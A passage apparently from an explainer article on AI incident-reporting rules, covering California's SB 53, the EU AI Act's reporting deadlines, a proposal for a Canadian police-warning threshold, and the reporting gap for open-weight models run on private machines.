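US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material. The newer AI laws deal mainly with disasters and serious failures, and they don't specify when a provider should warn the police about one dangerous user. Eby wants Canada to set a national threshold for such warnings.

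California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Critical safety incidents include theft of model weights that leads to injury or death, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The Tumbler Ridge attack, which killed eight people and injured 27, was below that threshold.

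The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. The voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for a first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. Companies that haven't signed the code must still report incidents under the Act.

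### Open weights on a private computer

These measures don't affect people who run an open-weight model on their own machines, because the developer never receives their conversations. The developer may still have to report a serious incident involving its model, but it would have to learn of the incident from someone else. Someone whom OpenAI or Anthropic has banned or refused verified status can download such a model without asking permission.

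A recruitment firm that runs a model on its own server can keep logs and watch for misuse by its staff, but a criminal working alone has no reason to do so. Private use also benefits honest people. For example, a patient can discuss an illness without a company storing the conversation.
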